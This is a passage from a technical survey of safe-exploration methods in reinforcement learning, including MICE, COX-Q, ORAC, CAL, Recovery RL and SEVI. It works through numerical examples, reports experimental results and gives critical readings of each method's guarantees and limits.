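CSC's overestimate of risk can grow over time. Suppose the junction robot makes 900 more trips, all on A because the filter rejects B, while the policy still proposes B with probability 0.04. B's share of the buffer drops from 4 in 104 to 4 in 1,004. The term that overestimates risk grows from 0.02 to 4.5, so B's estimated risk reaches its maximum of 1 without any new evidence about B. The policy update could stop this growth only by making the policy propose B less often, which wouldn't produce any trips on B either. An owner who knows that A is safe might accept losing B, but if every route to the goal were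 unfamiliar, the robot would never reach it.

Later experiments show that this caution can reduce task performance. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran CSC for 2 million steps on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 10. CSC satisfied the constraint better than the other off-policy method they tested, but its task performance was conservative or suboptimal. They report this comparison only as curves. In two further tasks, raising CSC's initial Lagrange multiplier reduced both failures and reward.

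Early failures can have the same effect even without a conservative critic. In a small grid world, Mani and colleagues trained a standard DQN agent to reach a goal without stepping into water, with a heavy penalty for each failure. The agent soon assigned low values everywhere and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. In another test, a robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. Lowering CPO's cost limit reduced failures, but at a limit of 0.01 the hand learned not to move at all. The team chose a limit of 0.1 for their experiments.

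Their own remedy was to give the policy more precise information about danger. A separate network predicts how many steps remain until the next unsafe state, giving a probability for each range of steps, and the policy receives this prediction as part of its state. The network learns from the agent's recent experience, without prior data. The table shows its effect on CPO, averaged over five seeds.

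| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with predicted steps to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pen: final reward | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Pen: failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving: final success rate | 9% | 47% |
| Driving: total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |

Reward and safety during training improved together, so at least part of the usual trade-off comes from inaccurate estimates of risk. However, the driving success rate varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, and agents still dropped the pen thousands of times, so exploration was far from safe.

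Other researchers train several cost critics and add a multiple k of their disagreement to their average estimate to make it more cautious. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses this margin for costs, on the grounds that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly. The paper accepts that the margin leaves fewer policies to choose from.

The right size for the margin is hard to know in advance. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the weight κ of its cost penalty in two environments. At κ = 0 and 0.1, the agent often broke the constraint, and at κ = 10 it often failed to learn the task. With the paper's full method, which adjusts the penalty during training, a simulated cheetah exceeded its speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes, but the method could not avoid violations in a car-racing task with image inputs.

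The dilemma persists in recent benchmarks. *COP-Q* (2026) compares several versions of soft actor-critic with a cost limit. The version with a single ordinary cost critic exceeded the limit on three of the walking robots, which the paper attributes to underestimated costs. On navigation tasks, two versions with cautious cost critics settled at almost zero cost, well below the limit, and earned substantially less reward than COP-Q. The paper attributes this to making each critic conservative separately. COP-Q instead models how the uncertainties in reward and cost vary together, and in these tests it earned more reward without sacrificing safety.

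## MICE: counting visits to dangerous states

Conservative Safety Critics raise the estimated risk of any action that is rare in the data, which can permanently keep an agent from taking safe actions. MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), by Gao and colleagues, raises cost estimates only near states where the agent has already incurred a cost. They argue that cost critics tend to underestimate costs, and that this error causes many of the violations during training.

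### Why noisy costs come out too low

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and an agent is in a state with two actions, each with a true future cost of 28. The critic's estimate for each action is independently either 8 too high or 8 too low, with equal probability, so its errors average zero. An agent that wants to reduce cost picks the action with the lower estimate, which is 20 in three cases out of four and 36 in the fourth, for an average of 24. The state therefore looks acceptable on average, even though both actions break the limit.

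This underestimation of cost is the counterpart of the overestimated rewards in offline learning, and a critic trained with a minimum over next actions passes the error back to earlier states in the same way. With γ = 0.99, the average target for a cost-free step into this state is 23.8, but the correct value is 27.7.

CPO and PID-Lagrangian don't take a minimum over actions, because their policies change by small gradient steps. For this case, Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from TD3. Take a policy that is over its limit and imagine two small updates to reduce its cost. One follows the critic's estimates and produces policy E, while the other follows the true costs and produces policy T. Then

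estimated cost of E ≤ estimated cost of T ≤ true cost of T ≤ true cost of E

The outer two inequalities hold because each update minimises its own measure of cost. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not overestimate the cost of T on average. If it holds, any error in the critic's cost estimate for the policy the agent adopts will be an underestimate.

### Measuring the gap

To check this, Gao and colleagues trained agents with CPO and PID-Lagrangian and compared the critics' estimates with the true costs in various states. They computed each true cost by averaging the discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated costs during training in several environments. The paper plots the gap as curves but doesn't give its size in numbers.

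PID-Lagrangian is a useful test case because it already controls the multiplier well. OmniSafe's *Case Study* found that the largest violations were much smaller with PID control than with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. But controlling the multiplier better does not correct the critic's cost estimates.

Li and colleagues found the same bias in off-policy methods. Early in training on five navigation tasks, the critics underestimated costs and the agents exceeded their cost limits, both while collecting data and in tests. They conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse, more than the way the agent explores. They suggest training the critic more often on informative past transitions.

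Neither measurement shows that the noisy minimum is the cause. A neural network whose outputs start near zero will underestimate any substantial cost until it has seen enough examples, which takes longer when costs are sparse. The two explanations need somewhat different remedies, because averaging several critics reduces noise but doesn't add examples of dangerous states.

The critic does harm when it underestimates the cost of dangerous states more than that of safe ones. If it underestimated every state's cost by the same amount, the direction of CPO's cost-reducing step would hardly change, because that direction depends on differences between costs.

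### From a memory to an extra cost

MICE therefore adds an *intrinsic cost*, a cost that the agent generates itself, to the one it receives from the environment. The calculation has four steps:

1. Store every state in which the agent incurred a positive cost. The memory holds unsafe states collected by the policy from the previous round.
2. Compress each state by multiplying it by a fixed matrix of random numbers. A mathematical result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that such a projection roughly preserves the distances between points, and shorter lists of numbers are quicker to compare.
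3. Find the ten stored states closest to the current one, and convert each distance l into a similarity K = ξ/(l² + ξ), where ξ is 0.001.
4. Add up the similarities and take the square root.

Suppose the memory holds only three states, at squared distances of 0, 0.001 and 0.1 from the current state. Their similarities are 1, 0.5 and about 0.01, which sum to 1.51 and give an intrinsic cost of about 1.23. Without the most distant state, it would still be 1.22, so the cost depends almost entirely on close matches. With ten exact matches, it would reach its maximum of 3.16. MICE then normalises the intrinsic costs to keep training stable.

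The cost critic trains on the target

c + β c_I + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

where c is the cost from the environment, c_I is the intrinsic cost and β is a weight. Since c_I is never negative, the target can only rise.

For example, suppose route C at the junction crosses a ledge where half the robots fall off. An ordinary critic receives a cost of 1 from half the crossings and 0 from the rest, so a few lucky crossings make the ledge look safe. Once MICE has stored one fall, every later crossing adds an intrinsic cost as long as that fall stays in memory, even when the robot crosses safely. The critic then propagates this cost back to the decision to take C.

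The memory stores states without actions, so how well the method works depends on what the state contains. In the simplest version of the junction, the robot makes a single decision and its state records only that it is at the junction. A wreck on C would then mark the junction as dangerous, and A, B and C would all get the same intrinsic cost, giving the robot no new reason to avoid C. This is less of a problem in navigation tasks, where the state includes readings of how close the hazards are.

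### A weight that follows the bias

Too large an intrinsic cost would make the agent overcautious, so MICE adjusts β after each update:

β_new = max{ γⁿ ( β − α ε / c_I ), 0 }

Here ε is the critic's estimate minus the true cost, α is the critic's step size and n is the number of updates so far. The true cost is unknown, so MICE substitutes the discounted cost observed along trajectories of the current policy. β tends to rise when the critic's estimate is too low (negative ε) and falls when it is too high.

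With β = 1, α = 0.1 and c_I = 1.23, an underestimate of 5 gives a weight of 1.41 and an overestimate of 5 gives 0.59. The weight is then multiplied by γⁿ, which makes the intrinsic cost fade. Taken literally, the formula shrinks β to about 1% of its starting value within 30 updates when γ = 0.99 and there is no bias. By update 500, an underestimate of 5 would add only about 0.003 to the weight, compared with 0.41 without the factor, so the memory would give little help to an agent that met a new danger late in training.

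MICE fades the intrinsic cost to zero so that the critic's estimates provably converge to the correct costs instead of staying too high. The proof assumes that the critic stores its values in a table and that the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often. Those pairs include dangerous ones, so the theorem cannot guarantee safe training.

### Keeping the memory relevant

A memory of dangerous states is useful only if the new policy visits similar states. If an update sent the robot to another part of the building, its memory of hazards near the entrance would not help it there. MICE therefore keeps each new policy within a KL divergence of 0.01 from the policy that filled the memory.

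MICE-CPO uses CPO's ordinary update and recovery step, but its cost advantage includes the weighted intrinsic cost. MICE-PIDLag feeds the combined forecast into the PID controller, so the multiplier can rise before the environment's own cost does.

Gao and colleagues prove that an exact MICE update satisfies

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d − I + (CPO's worst-case allowance)

where I is the new policy's expected total of weighted intrinsic cost. In the earlier numerical example for CPO, an average weighted intrinsic cost of 0.1 per step would make I equal to 10 and lower the possible excess from about 140 to 130, so the bound would still be vacuous. The improvement also vanishes for a policy that stays away from the remembered states, since I is then close to zero. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing which way the intrinsic cost pushes.

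### Violations and reward during training

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight main tasks. In four Safety Gym tasks, a point robot or a car had to reach goals among hazards or circle an area without leaving it. In four others, simulated walking robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each agent trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25 per episode, and each method ran with six random seeds. The main comparison methods were PID-Lagrangian, Sauté RL, a projection method called CUP, and Simmer, which gives the agent a safety budget and changes it gradually during training.

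The paper reports rewards and costs as learning curves, without totals for violations. On the navigation tasks, MICE significantly reduced violations and earned rewards similar to or higher than those of the other methods. On the speed-limit tasks, it had no constraint violations throughout training, meaning that its average cost stayed below 25, though individual unsafe steps could still occur. Sauté RL and Simmer, which aim for zero violations, met the limit about as well on these tasks but earned less reward.

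PID-Lagrangian earned more reward than MICE with the simulated cheetah, and CPO earned more than MICE-CPO when the car had to reach goals, but both competing agents exceeded the cost limit. In two harder tasks, where a robot had to press the right button among moving obstacles, MICE met the constraint better than CPO with comparable reward.

A second comparison, which used 1,000-episode averages, supports the diagnosis. MICE's critic estimated much higher costs than the other methods did, and the gap between its estimates and the true cost approached zero.

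A simpler remedy is to train two cost critics and use the higher of their estimates, whereas TD3 uses the lower of two reward estimates. Gao and colleagues tried this with PID-Lagrangian on two tasks. It reduced but did not remove the bias, and MICE met the constraint better and earned more reward. They attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks. In the earlier two-action example, using the higher estimate for each action would raise the average minimum from 24 to 29, slightly above the true cost of 28, if the critics' errors were independent, but it would stay at 24 if both critics always made the same error.

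### Does the memory matter?

Any extra cost makes an agent more cautious, so the gain might have nothing to do with the memory. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. All three lowered the reward, and the agent violated the constraint more often with 5 than with 3. MICE did better than all of them. A constant adds the same cost in every state, so this result is good evidence that where the extra cost is applied matters as well as its size.

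In other tests, comparing the current state with more neighbours made the policy safer but slowed the computation, while using too few could lead to more violations. MICE uses ten. Removing the random projection substantially lengthened training and did not improve reward or safety.

In further tests on the point robot, MICE reportedly adapted to cost limits of 0, 15 and 25. Even at a limit of zero, though, MICE adds no intrinsic cost until the agent has taken its first unsafe step.

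### Familiar danger and unknown danger

MICE adapts its similarity measure from Never Give Up, an exploration method that rewards low counts, but MICE counts only matches with dangerous states, and its intrinsic cost rises with the count. The cost is therefore high near a dangerous state that the agent has encountered many times, where an anti-exploration penalty would be close to zero.

MICE does not protect the agent from dangers it has not yet met. Before the first wreck on C, the intrinsic cost there is zero, and only the trust region keeps the robot from moving to C at once. Conservative Safety Critics can flag C without any failures. MICE suits tasks where unsafe steps are frequent and each does limited harm, as in Safety Gym. It is a poor fit where a single failure is unacceptable, or where failures are so rare that the memory stays nearly empty.

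The agent may also return to a danger because neural networks can forget what they learned about it. Gao and colleagues present the memory as a defence against this known weakness. But a memory filled only by the previous round's policy would no longer contain a danger once the agent had avoided it for a round. Keeping older entries would prevent this, but it would make the search longer and leave more entries from places the policy no longer visits.

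For domains such as autonomous driving, where collecting unsafe states is too expensive, Gao and colleagues propose filling the memory from existing datasets and resampling the entries to suit the current policy. This requires datasets that already include unsafe states. Because noisy cost signals could put harmless states into the memory, they also suggest storing a state only if its expected future cost exceeds a threshold. If that estimate came from a critic that underestimates costs, the memory would miss some of the states that are most important to store.

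## COX-Q: optimistic exploration inside a cost limit

MICE corrects the cost critics of on-policy methods, which optimise the policy that collects their data. Off-policy methods have an additional problem because they collect data with one policy and optimise another. The exploration policy adds noise or deliberately tries uncertain actions, whereas the finished policy usually takes the average action. Training can therefore incur high safety costs even when the finished policy is safe.

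Suppose that at the junction, the policy being optimised always takes route A, which never fails, but the exploration policy takes C on one trip in five. Tests of the finished policy show no wrecks, but the robot is wrecked on 10% of training trips, twice the limit. The Lagrange multiplier doesn't help, because off-policy methods usually update it from the estimated cost of the policy being optimised. That cost is zero here, so the multiplier stays at zero. Studies of off-policy methods therefore have to report *training cost*, from data collection, separately from *test cost*, although the two are the same for on-policy methods.

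### CAL: a cautious cost estimate

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a small error in a cost critic can push the Lagrange multiplier the wrong way. If the limit is 10 and the true cost is 9, an estimate of 11 makes the multiplier rise when it should fall. The paper also found that soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier (SAC-Lag) severely underestimated costs and often exceeded the cost limit.

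Their method, CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), guards against this with the familiar margin of k times the disagreement among several cost critics. It also replaces the multiplier λ in the policy update with

max{ 0, λ + κ (cautious cost estimate − d) }

where κ is a positive constant. With λ = 5, κ = 10 and a limit of 10, an estimate of 10.2 raises the weight on cost to 7 at once, and an estimate of 9.8 lowers it to 3. This does the same job as the proportional term in the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues.

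On Safety Gym and speed-limit tasks, CAL matched the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. With k = 0, the agent never reached a policy within the limit on two button-pressing tasks, and with κ = 0, performance oscillated severely. On one of the button-pressing tasks, where costs are rare, even the cautious estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training.

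Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for advertising slots and should meet each advertiser's target return. The policy could change only once a week, so every policy that collected data was also in live use. In the fourth week, CAL brought in 226 units of payments and missed 17.3% of the return targets, which is still a high rate. The next-best method brought in 96 units and missed 19.5%.

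Needing fewer trials matters less in a fast simulator. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that soft actor-critic and its Lagrangian version performed as well as their on-policy counterparts but processed only about a third as many steps in the same time.

### Shifting the action towards high estimates

CAL's agent explores by adding random noise to its actions. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) identifies two weaknesses in this method. First, standard algorithms train the policy on the lower of two reward estimates to avoid overestimation. If that lower estimate has a false peak, the policy settles there and its random variation shrinks, so it rarely tries the actions that would expose the mistake. Second, the noise is symmetric, so a policy that has been moving steadily in one direction still spends half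 its trials on actions that earlier policies have already tried.

Optimistic actor-critic (OAC) uses a separate policy for exploration. It computes an upper estimate of reward, the average of the two critics plus a multiple β of half their difference. If the critics estimate 1.0 and 3.0 and β is 4, the upper estimate is 6.0, while the usual lower one is 1.0. In every state, the agent then shifts its average action in the direction that raises the upper estimate fastest:

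μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

Here μ_T is the average action of the policy being optimised, Σ describes how widely its actions vary, g is the slope of the upper estimate, and δ is the limit on the KL divergence between the two policies. With a single action variable, the shift is √(2δ) standard deviations, which is 0.2 standard deviations when δ = 0.02 and one when δ = 0.5.

The critics and the policy still train on the lower estimate, so optimism affects only which data the agent collects. OAC also tries only actions close to the current one, whereas a count-based bonus can lead an agent all the way to an unfamiliar place. On a simulated humanoid, OAC scored 5,033 at the end of training, compared with 4,586 for soft actor-critic, and the 90% confidence intervals did not overlap.

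OAC has no cost signal. Ciosek and colleagues note that its KL limit makes catastrophically bad actions less likely, but an action close to the current one can still be dangerous.

### ORAC: adding a pull towards low cost

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues applied this kind of exploration to problems with a cost limit. They started from worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which limits the average cost of the worst episodes instead of the average over all episodes. They found that this caution could stop the agent from discovering a safe solution.

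One example is a maze with two paths and a cost limit of 5. The long path always costs 4. The short path usually costs 2, but it costs 20 if a guard is there, which happens in 15% of episodes. Its average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit, so an agent that considers only averages takes it. An agent that limits the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes should take the long path, but WCSAC learned to do so in only 60% of runs. In the other runs it learned to take neither path, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long one.

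McCarthy and colleagues' method, ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), shifts the agent's action to increase

upper reward estimate − w × lower cost estimate

The weight w is the Lagrange multiplier plus the lower cost estimate minus the limit, or zero if that total is negative. With a multiplier of 2 and a limit of 10, w is 4 when the estimate is 12 and 0 when it is 8. ORAC found the long path in every run, but this fell to 80% of runs when the guard was present only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for WCSAC. The team had to add a small reward in one corner of the maze to encourage agents to explore the long path at all.

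ORAC's finished policies also did well in tests. In a button-pressing task, the average cost of the worst half of episodes was limited to 10. ORAC's was 9.6 and WCSAC's was 11.9, with nearly the same reward. In a simulation of a building with power cuts, ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC, and its cost was slightly higher but within the limit.

None of this bounds the cost of collecting the data. Using the lower cost estimate steers exploration towards actions whose danger is uncertain. Suppose route C has a failure probability of 0.5, and one critic estimates it at 0 and another at 1. Their average is correct, but ORAC's lower estimate with its usual setting is 0. A Conservative Safety Critic would overestimate the probability instead. The shifts can also be large. Taken literally, ORAC's formula starts with a shift of four standard deviations, a KL divergence of 8, and reduces it to zero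 during training. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and is meant only to produce safe policies at deployment.

### COX-Q: choosing the direction

COX-Q (constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning), by Li and colleagues, keeps OAC's shift but uses the cost critics to choose the shift's direction and then its length.

When the estimated cost is within the limit, the agent follows g_r, the gradient of the upper reward estimate, and ignores cost. The paper's pseudo-code differs from its text here by also subtracting a weighted cost gradient. When the estimated cost is over the limit, the agent starts from g_r − λg_c, where g_c is the gradient of the lower cost estimate. It then picks the closest direction in which the estimated reward does not fall and the estimated cost does not rise.

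Suppose an action has two components that vary equally. Each unit of the first raises reward by 2 and cost by 1, while each unit of the second raises reward by 1 and doesn't affect cost.

- With λ = 1, the starting direction is (1, 1), which raises the cost. COX-Q changes it to (0, 1), which still raises the reward and leaves the cost unchanged.
- With λ = 3, the starting direction is (−1, 1), which lowers both cost and reward. COX-Q changes it to (−0.6, 1.2), which lowers the cost and leaves the reward unchanged.

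Sometimes no such direction exists. If a robot controls only its speed, and going faster brings more reward and more cost, the shift is zero and the robot acts on its ordinary policy. COX-Q's exploration never lowers estimated reward to improve safety, so only the policy update can reduce the cost here.

### COX-Q: choosing the step length

The second rule uses the average cost estimate. Suppose the cost limit is 10, the estimated cost is 8, and the cost rises by 4 per unit of step in the chosen direction. The KL limit allows a step of up to 0.8, which would bring the cost to 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2. The remaining budget is 2, so COX-Q cuts the step to 2/4 = 0.5, which brings the predicted cost to 10.

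If the estimated cost were 6, the agent could take the full step and reach an estimated cost of 9.2. If the estimate were 11 and the cost were rising in the chosen direction, the step would be zero. If the cost falls in that direction, the agent always takes the full step. The direction (0, 1) in the example above, which leaves the cost unchanged, would get a step of zero if the average cost estimate had the same slope as the lower estimate.

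This rule can fail if the critic is wrong. If the critic estimates a cost of 8 but the true cost is 12, the agent is already over the limit, and the step of 0.5 takes it further over. Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q does not effectively control the cost of data collection when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

Even with a perfect critic, the agent could exceed the cost limit. The critic estimates the cost of one exploratory action followed by the ordinary policy, but the agent shifts its action again at the next step. It can therefore use the same remaining budget many times in one episode.

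COX-Q also adjusts the largest allowed step by comparing the average cost in recent data with the limit. The adjustment is meant to shrink the step when that average exceeds the limit, but the formula as printed would enlarge it, which is probably a sign error. Li and colleagues introduced the adjustment mainly because the slope can keep changing sign near an optimum, which turns the shift into noise. It also responds to costs the agent actually incurred while exploring, which neither the multiplier nor the step rule does.

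### Truncated quantile critics

COX-Q's critics predict a range of outcomes rather than a single average. Each critic outputs a set of *quantiles*, values that divide the possible totals into equally likely parts. COX-Q adapts a technique designed for rewards in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020). The technique pools the quantiles from all the critics, sorts them and drops some of the highest, which makes the reward estimate more cautious. For costs, Li and colleagues drop some of the lowest instead.

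For example, suppose one cost critic predicts 0, 2 and 10, and another predicts 1, 3 and 14. The average of all six values is 5, and dropping the lowest two raises it to 7.25. The designer can finely control the bias by choosing how many values to drop, and pooling the values makes training more stable. The critics' disagreement about each quantile also provides the upper and lower estimates needed for exploration.

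Li and colleagues dropped low cost values only in the speed-limit tasks. In the navigation tasks, they dropped no values, because removing too many could suppress learning when rewards and costs are rare. Instead, they used a cautious estimate of the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. They also warn that because all the critics learn from the same pooled values, the critics may agree too much about unfamiliar actions, which would make the uncertainty estimates too small.

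### Speed limits and navigation

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on four simulated walking robots with speed limits and on five navigation tasks, with ten random seeds each. On the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q learned from far less data than the on-policy methods. Its test cost soon fell to almost zero, while its training cost stayed near or below the limit. Other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one robot. (The main text gives the limit as 5 unsafe steps per episode, but the appendix gives 25.)

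The COX-Q paper tests which part of the method was responsible by training one version with the quantile critics but no optimistic exploration, and another with ORAC's exploration rule. The critics accounted for most of the gain in reward. Both exploration rules raised the training cost compared with no optimistic exploration, but COX-Q's kept it within the limit on these tasks.

On the navigation tasks, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other methods, and its advantage was largest on three of the harder tasks. The on-policy methods met the cost limit of 10 but earned much less reward. COX-Q violated the limit early in training, while its critics underestimated costs, but its training and test costs both ended below the limit.

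Here the exploration rule made little difference, and all three versions performed about equally well. Reward and cost pulled the action in conflicting directions in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on a box-pushing task. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that, when cost signals are rare, underestimated costs are a bigger obstacle than the exploration rule. Consistent with this, *COP-Q* reached rewards comparable to ORAC's on three navigation tasks without any optimistic exploration.

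### Driving among other vehicles

The driving tests used SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent's car. The car had to overtake on a two-lane road and turn left at an intersection without traffic lights and at a T-junction. A collision, leaving the road or a serious rule violation each incurred a cost of 10. In earlier trials with a smaller cost for leaving the road, the car learned to drive off it instead of learning to avoid collisions.

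Li and colleagues trained each method for 512,000 steps and then ran 2,000 test episodes. "Unsafe events" in the table are collisions and departures from the road after the first 5,120 steps. A time-out means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Scenario | Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in tests | Time-outs in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | COX-Q | 1,123 | 12 | 0 |
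| Intersection | ORAC | 3,589 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection | CAL | 739 | 23 | 1 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 1,794 | 21 | 5 |
| T-junction | ORAC | 3,837 | 28 | 86 |
| T-junction | CAL | 1,675 | 36 | 17 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 0 |
| Overtaking | ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 887 |
| Overtaking | CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 1 |

The comparison with ORAC is the clearest evidence for COX-Q's exploration rule. Li and colleagues rebuilt ORAC with the same kind of quantile critics as COX-Q, so the two methods differed mainly in how they explored. COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events as ORAC during training in all three scenarios, and far fewer time-outs in tests.

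CAL, which has no optimistic exploration, had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in every scenario. At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more than CAL in training, but in tests it had 14 collisions and road departures, compared with CAL's 24. If those test rates are accurate and the training had taken place on real roads, a car trained with COX-Q would need about 77,000 trips to make up for the extra unsafe events. Li and colleagues ran CAL with one update per step instead of the original 20, because more updates made it too cautious when costs were rare.

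The driving results come from one training run per method, so a different random seed could change the ranking. Even for these trained policies, the difference between 12 and 18 collisions in 2,000 tests could easily be due to chance, and the difference between 12 and 23 is borderline statistically significant.

The cost limit was 0.01 per episode, equivalent to one unsafe event in 1,000 trips. No method came close to meeting it; COX-Q's best result, at the intersection, was seven unsafe events per 1,000 trips. The car was over the limit throughout training, so the adjustment based on recent costs would have reduced the exploratory shift to zero. Li and colleagues switched that adjustment off. The driving experiment therefore tests how COX-Q explores when already over its limit, but not whether it can keep costs within that limit during training.

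## SOOPER and recovery policies: handing control to a safer policy

COX-Q can shorten an exploratory step, but the agent then acts on its ordinary policy, which may itself exceed the cost limit. A designer can instead add a fallback policy and use a cost estimate to decide when to switch to it. The filter in Conservative Safety Critics also blocks risky actions, but it can only replace them with other actions proposed by the learning policy, which may all be dangerous.

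### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives a robot two policies. The *task policy* maximises reward and ignores constraint violations. The *recovery policy* minimises a critic's estimate of risk, the discounted probability of a constraint violation after a given action. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action whose estimated risk is at or below the threshold.

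The critic and the recovery policy start from recorded data that must include violations, so some accidents still happen, but people choose where and how. For the navigation tasks, the researchers steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle from various positions. For a task in which an arm had to lift one block out of a group, they added noise to the controls near the block to make toppling likely.

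Suppose the junction robot has such data, and its critic correctly estimates the risk of route C at 0.5 and of A and B at 0. The robot proposes C because it estimates C's reward at 3.0, but the recovery policy takes A instead, which earns 1.0. If the learner records only that A earned 1.0, its estimate for C stays at 3.0 and it proposes C on every trip. Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. The estimate for C then falls towards 1.0, and the robot starts to propose B, which is worth 1.5. Without this relabelling, the agent in the block task rarely succeeded.

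Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each, and on a surgical robot arm that had to reach a target using camera images without touching obstacles. Their score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations during training, with 1 added to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the physical robot. Most of the competing methods used the same pretrained risk critic, so the advantage came largely from using it to switch policies. The score does not show the absolute number of violations, though, since 99 successes with 9 violations and 999 successes with 99 violations both score 10.

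In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was not good enough to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could call a human supervisor at that point. *SafeExplorer* (2026) mainly targets cases where the recovery policy often fails, but its safety results all come from simulation and depend on already having a recovery controller.

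### Failure-Aware RL on a robot arm

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robot arms that have learned a task from demonstrations and then improve by trial and error. The goal is to prevent failures that require a person to step in, such as a ball rolling out of reach or a fragile object hitting a wall.

Their method replaces the risk critic with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next states and costs. Before each action, the model simulates the task policy's next few steps and adds up the predicted discounted cost. If the total is above a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead. The team trained the world model and the recovery policy before the trials and then kept them fixed, because there was too little failure data to improve the recovery policy safely online.

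Each task policy was trained for 1 million steps in simulation. The method reduced the number of episodes with a failure by 43.6% on average compared with the same learner without failure avoidance. The table compares the method with two variants. One uses the kind of critic used in Recovery RL, and the other plans its recovery actions with the world model instead of using a trained recovery policy.

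| Task | Episodes with a failure | With Recovery RL's critic | With planned recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Soccer within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Pushing a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Pushing past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model helped most in soccer, where the ball keeps rolling after the robot touches it. On the vase task, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. All versions still failed hundreds or thousands of times. Fine-tuning the same starting policies with CPO erased most of what they had learned. On the first task, CPO ended with an average return of 156, compared with 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL.

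The real-world tests used a Franka arm on three similar tasks, with 50 training episodes per task. For each task, people spent 30 to 60 minutes guiding the arm through successes, recoveries and deliberate failures. With the method, the learner had 73.1% fewer failures during training than without it. That figure counts steps in a failed state, so one long accident may count several times.

The team also reports an average performance gain of 11.3%. Its published returns show that this gain is over the method's own starting policies. The unprotected learner improved by about 15% from a lower start, but ended with a lower return on two of the three tasks.

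Li, Lei and colleagues prove that replacing risky actions can also speed up learning, but they assume that safe actions bring more long-run reward than risky ones. This assumption is plausible when a failure ends the task, but it is false at the junction if C really earns 3.0 on average despite the wrecks.

### Switching when the risk is uncertain

These switches fail if the risk estimate is low simply because the data contain nothing similar. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, therefore hand over control when the estimated risk is high or when the estimate has too little evidence behind it. Their critic outputs a risk estimate and three further numbers, from which it calculates

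uncertainty = b / [ ν (a − 1) ]

Here ν measures the evidence for the estimate, while a and b describe how noisy the outcomes are. With a = 3 and b = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 when ν is 1 and 0.05 when ν is 10. The threshold in the robot experiment was 0.45, so only the first case would trigger the recovery policy regardless of the estimated risk. One network computes all four numbers at once, which is faster than comparing several critics.

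The robot had to plug in a USB connector without touching protected parts of a circuit board or pressing too hard. Each method trained on the physical robot three times, in three-hour sessions. The table gives averages per session and the success rate of the finished policies.

| Method | Unsafe events during training | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
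| Recovery policy, ordinary risk critic | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery policy, SEVI's critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery policy, SEVI's critic, risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The last three methods shared the same recovery policy, so the comparison isolates the effect of the switch. Changing the critic made almost no difference until the researchers added the uncertainty test. Even then, an unsafe event occurred every 12 minutes on average. When the researchers added unfamiliar objects and moved the cables, the critic flagged only 57% of unsafe trajectories in advance, compared with 82% under familiar conditions. The method also needs examples of failure to set its thresholds, and Shithil and Liu state that it offers no formal guarantee.

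### Enlarging a set of safe behaviour

Methods with guarantees developed from a different idea, *safe-set expansion*. The learner starts with a small set of behaviours known to be safe and uses data from them to prove that others are safe too. Suppose an engineer is tuning a controller whose failure rate must stay at or below 5%. At a gain of 1.0, the controller is known to fail 1% of the time. The failure rate can rise by at most 2 percentage points for each change of 0.1 in the gain, so gains up to 1.2 must be safe. If a test at 1.2 also shows a failure rate of 1%, the safe range extends to 1.4.

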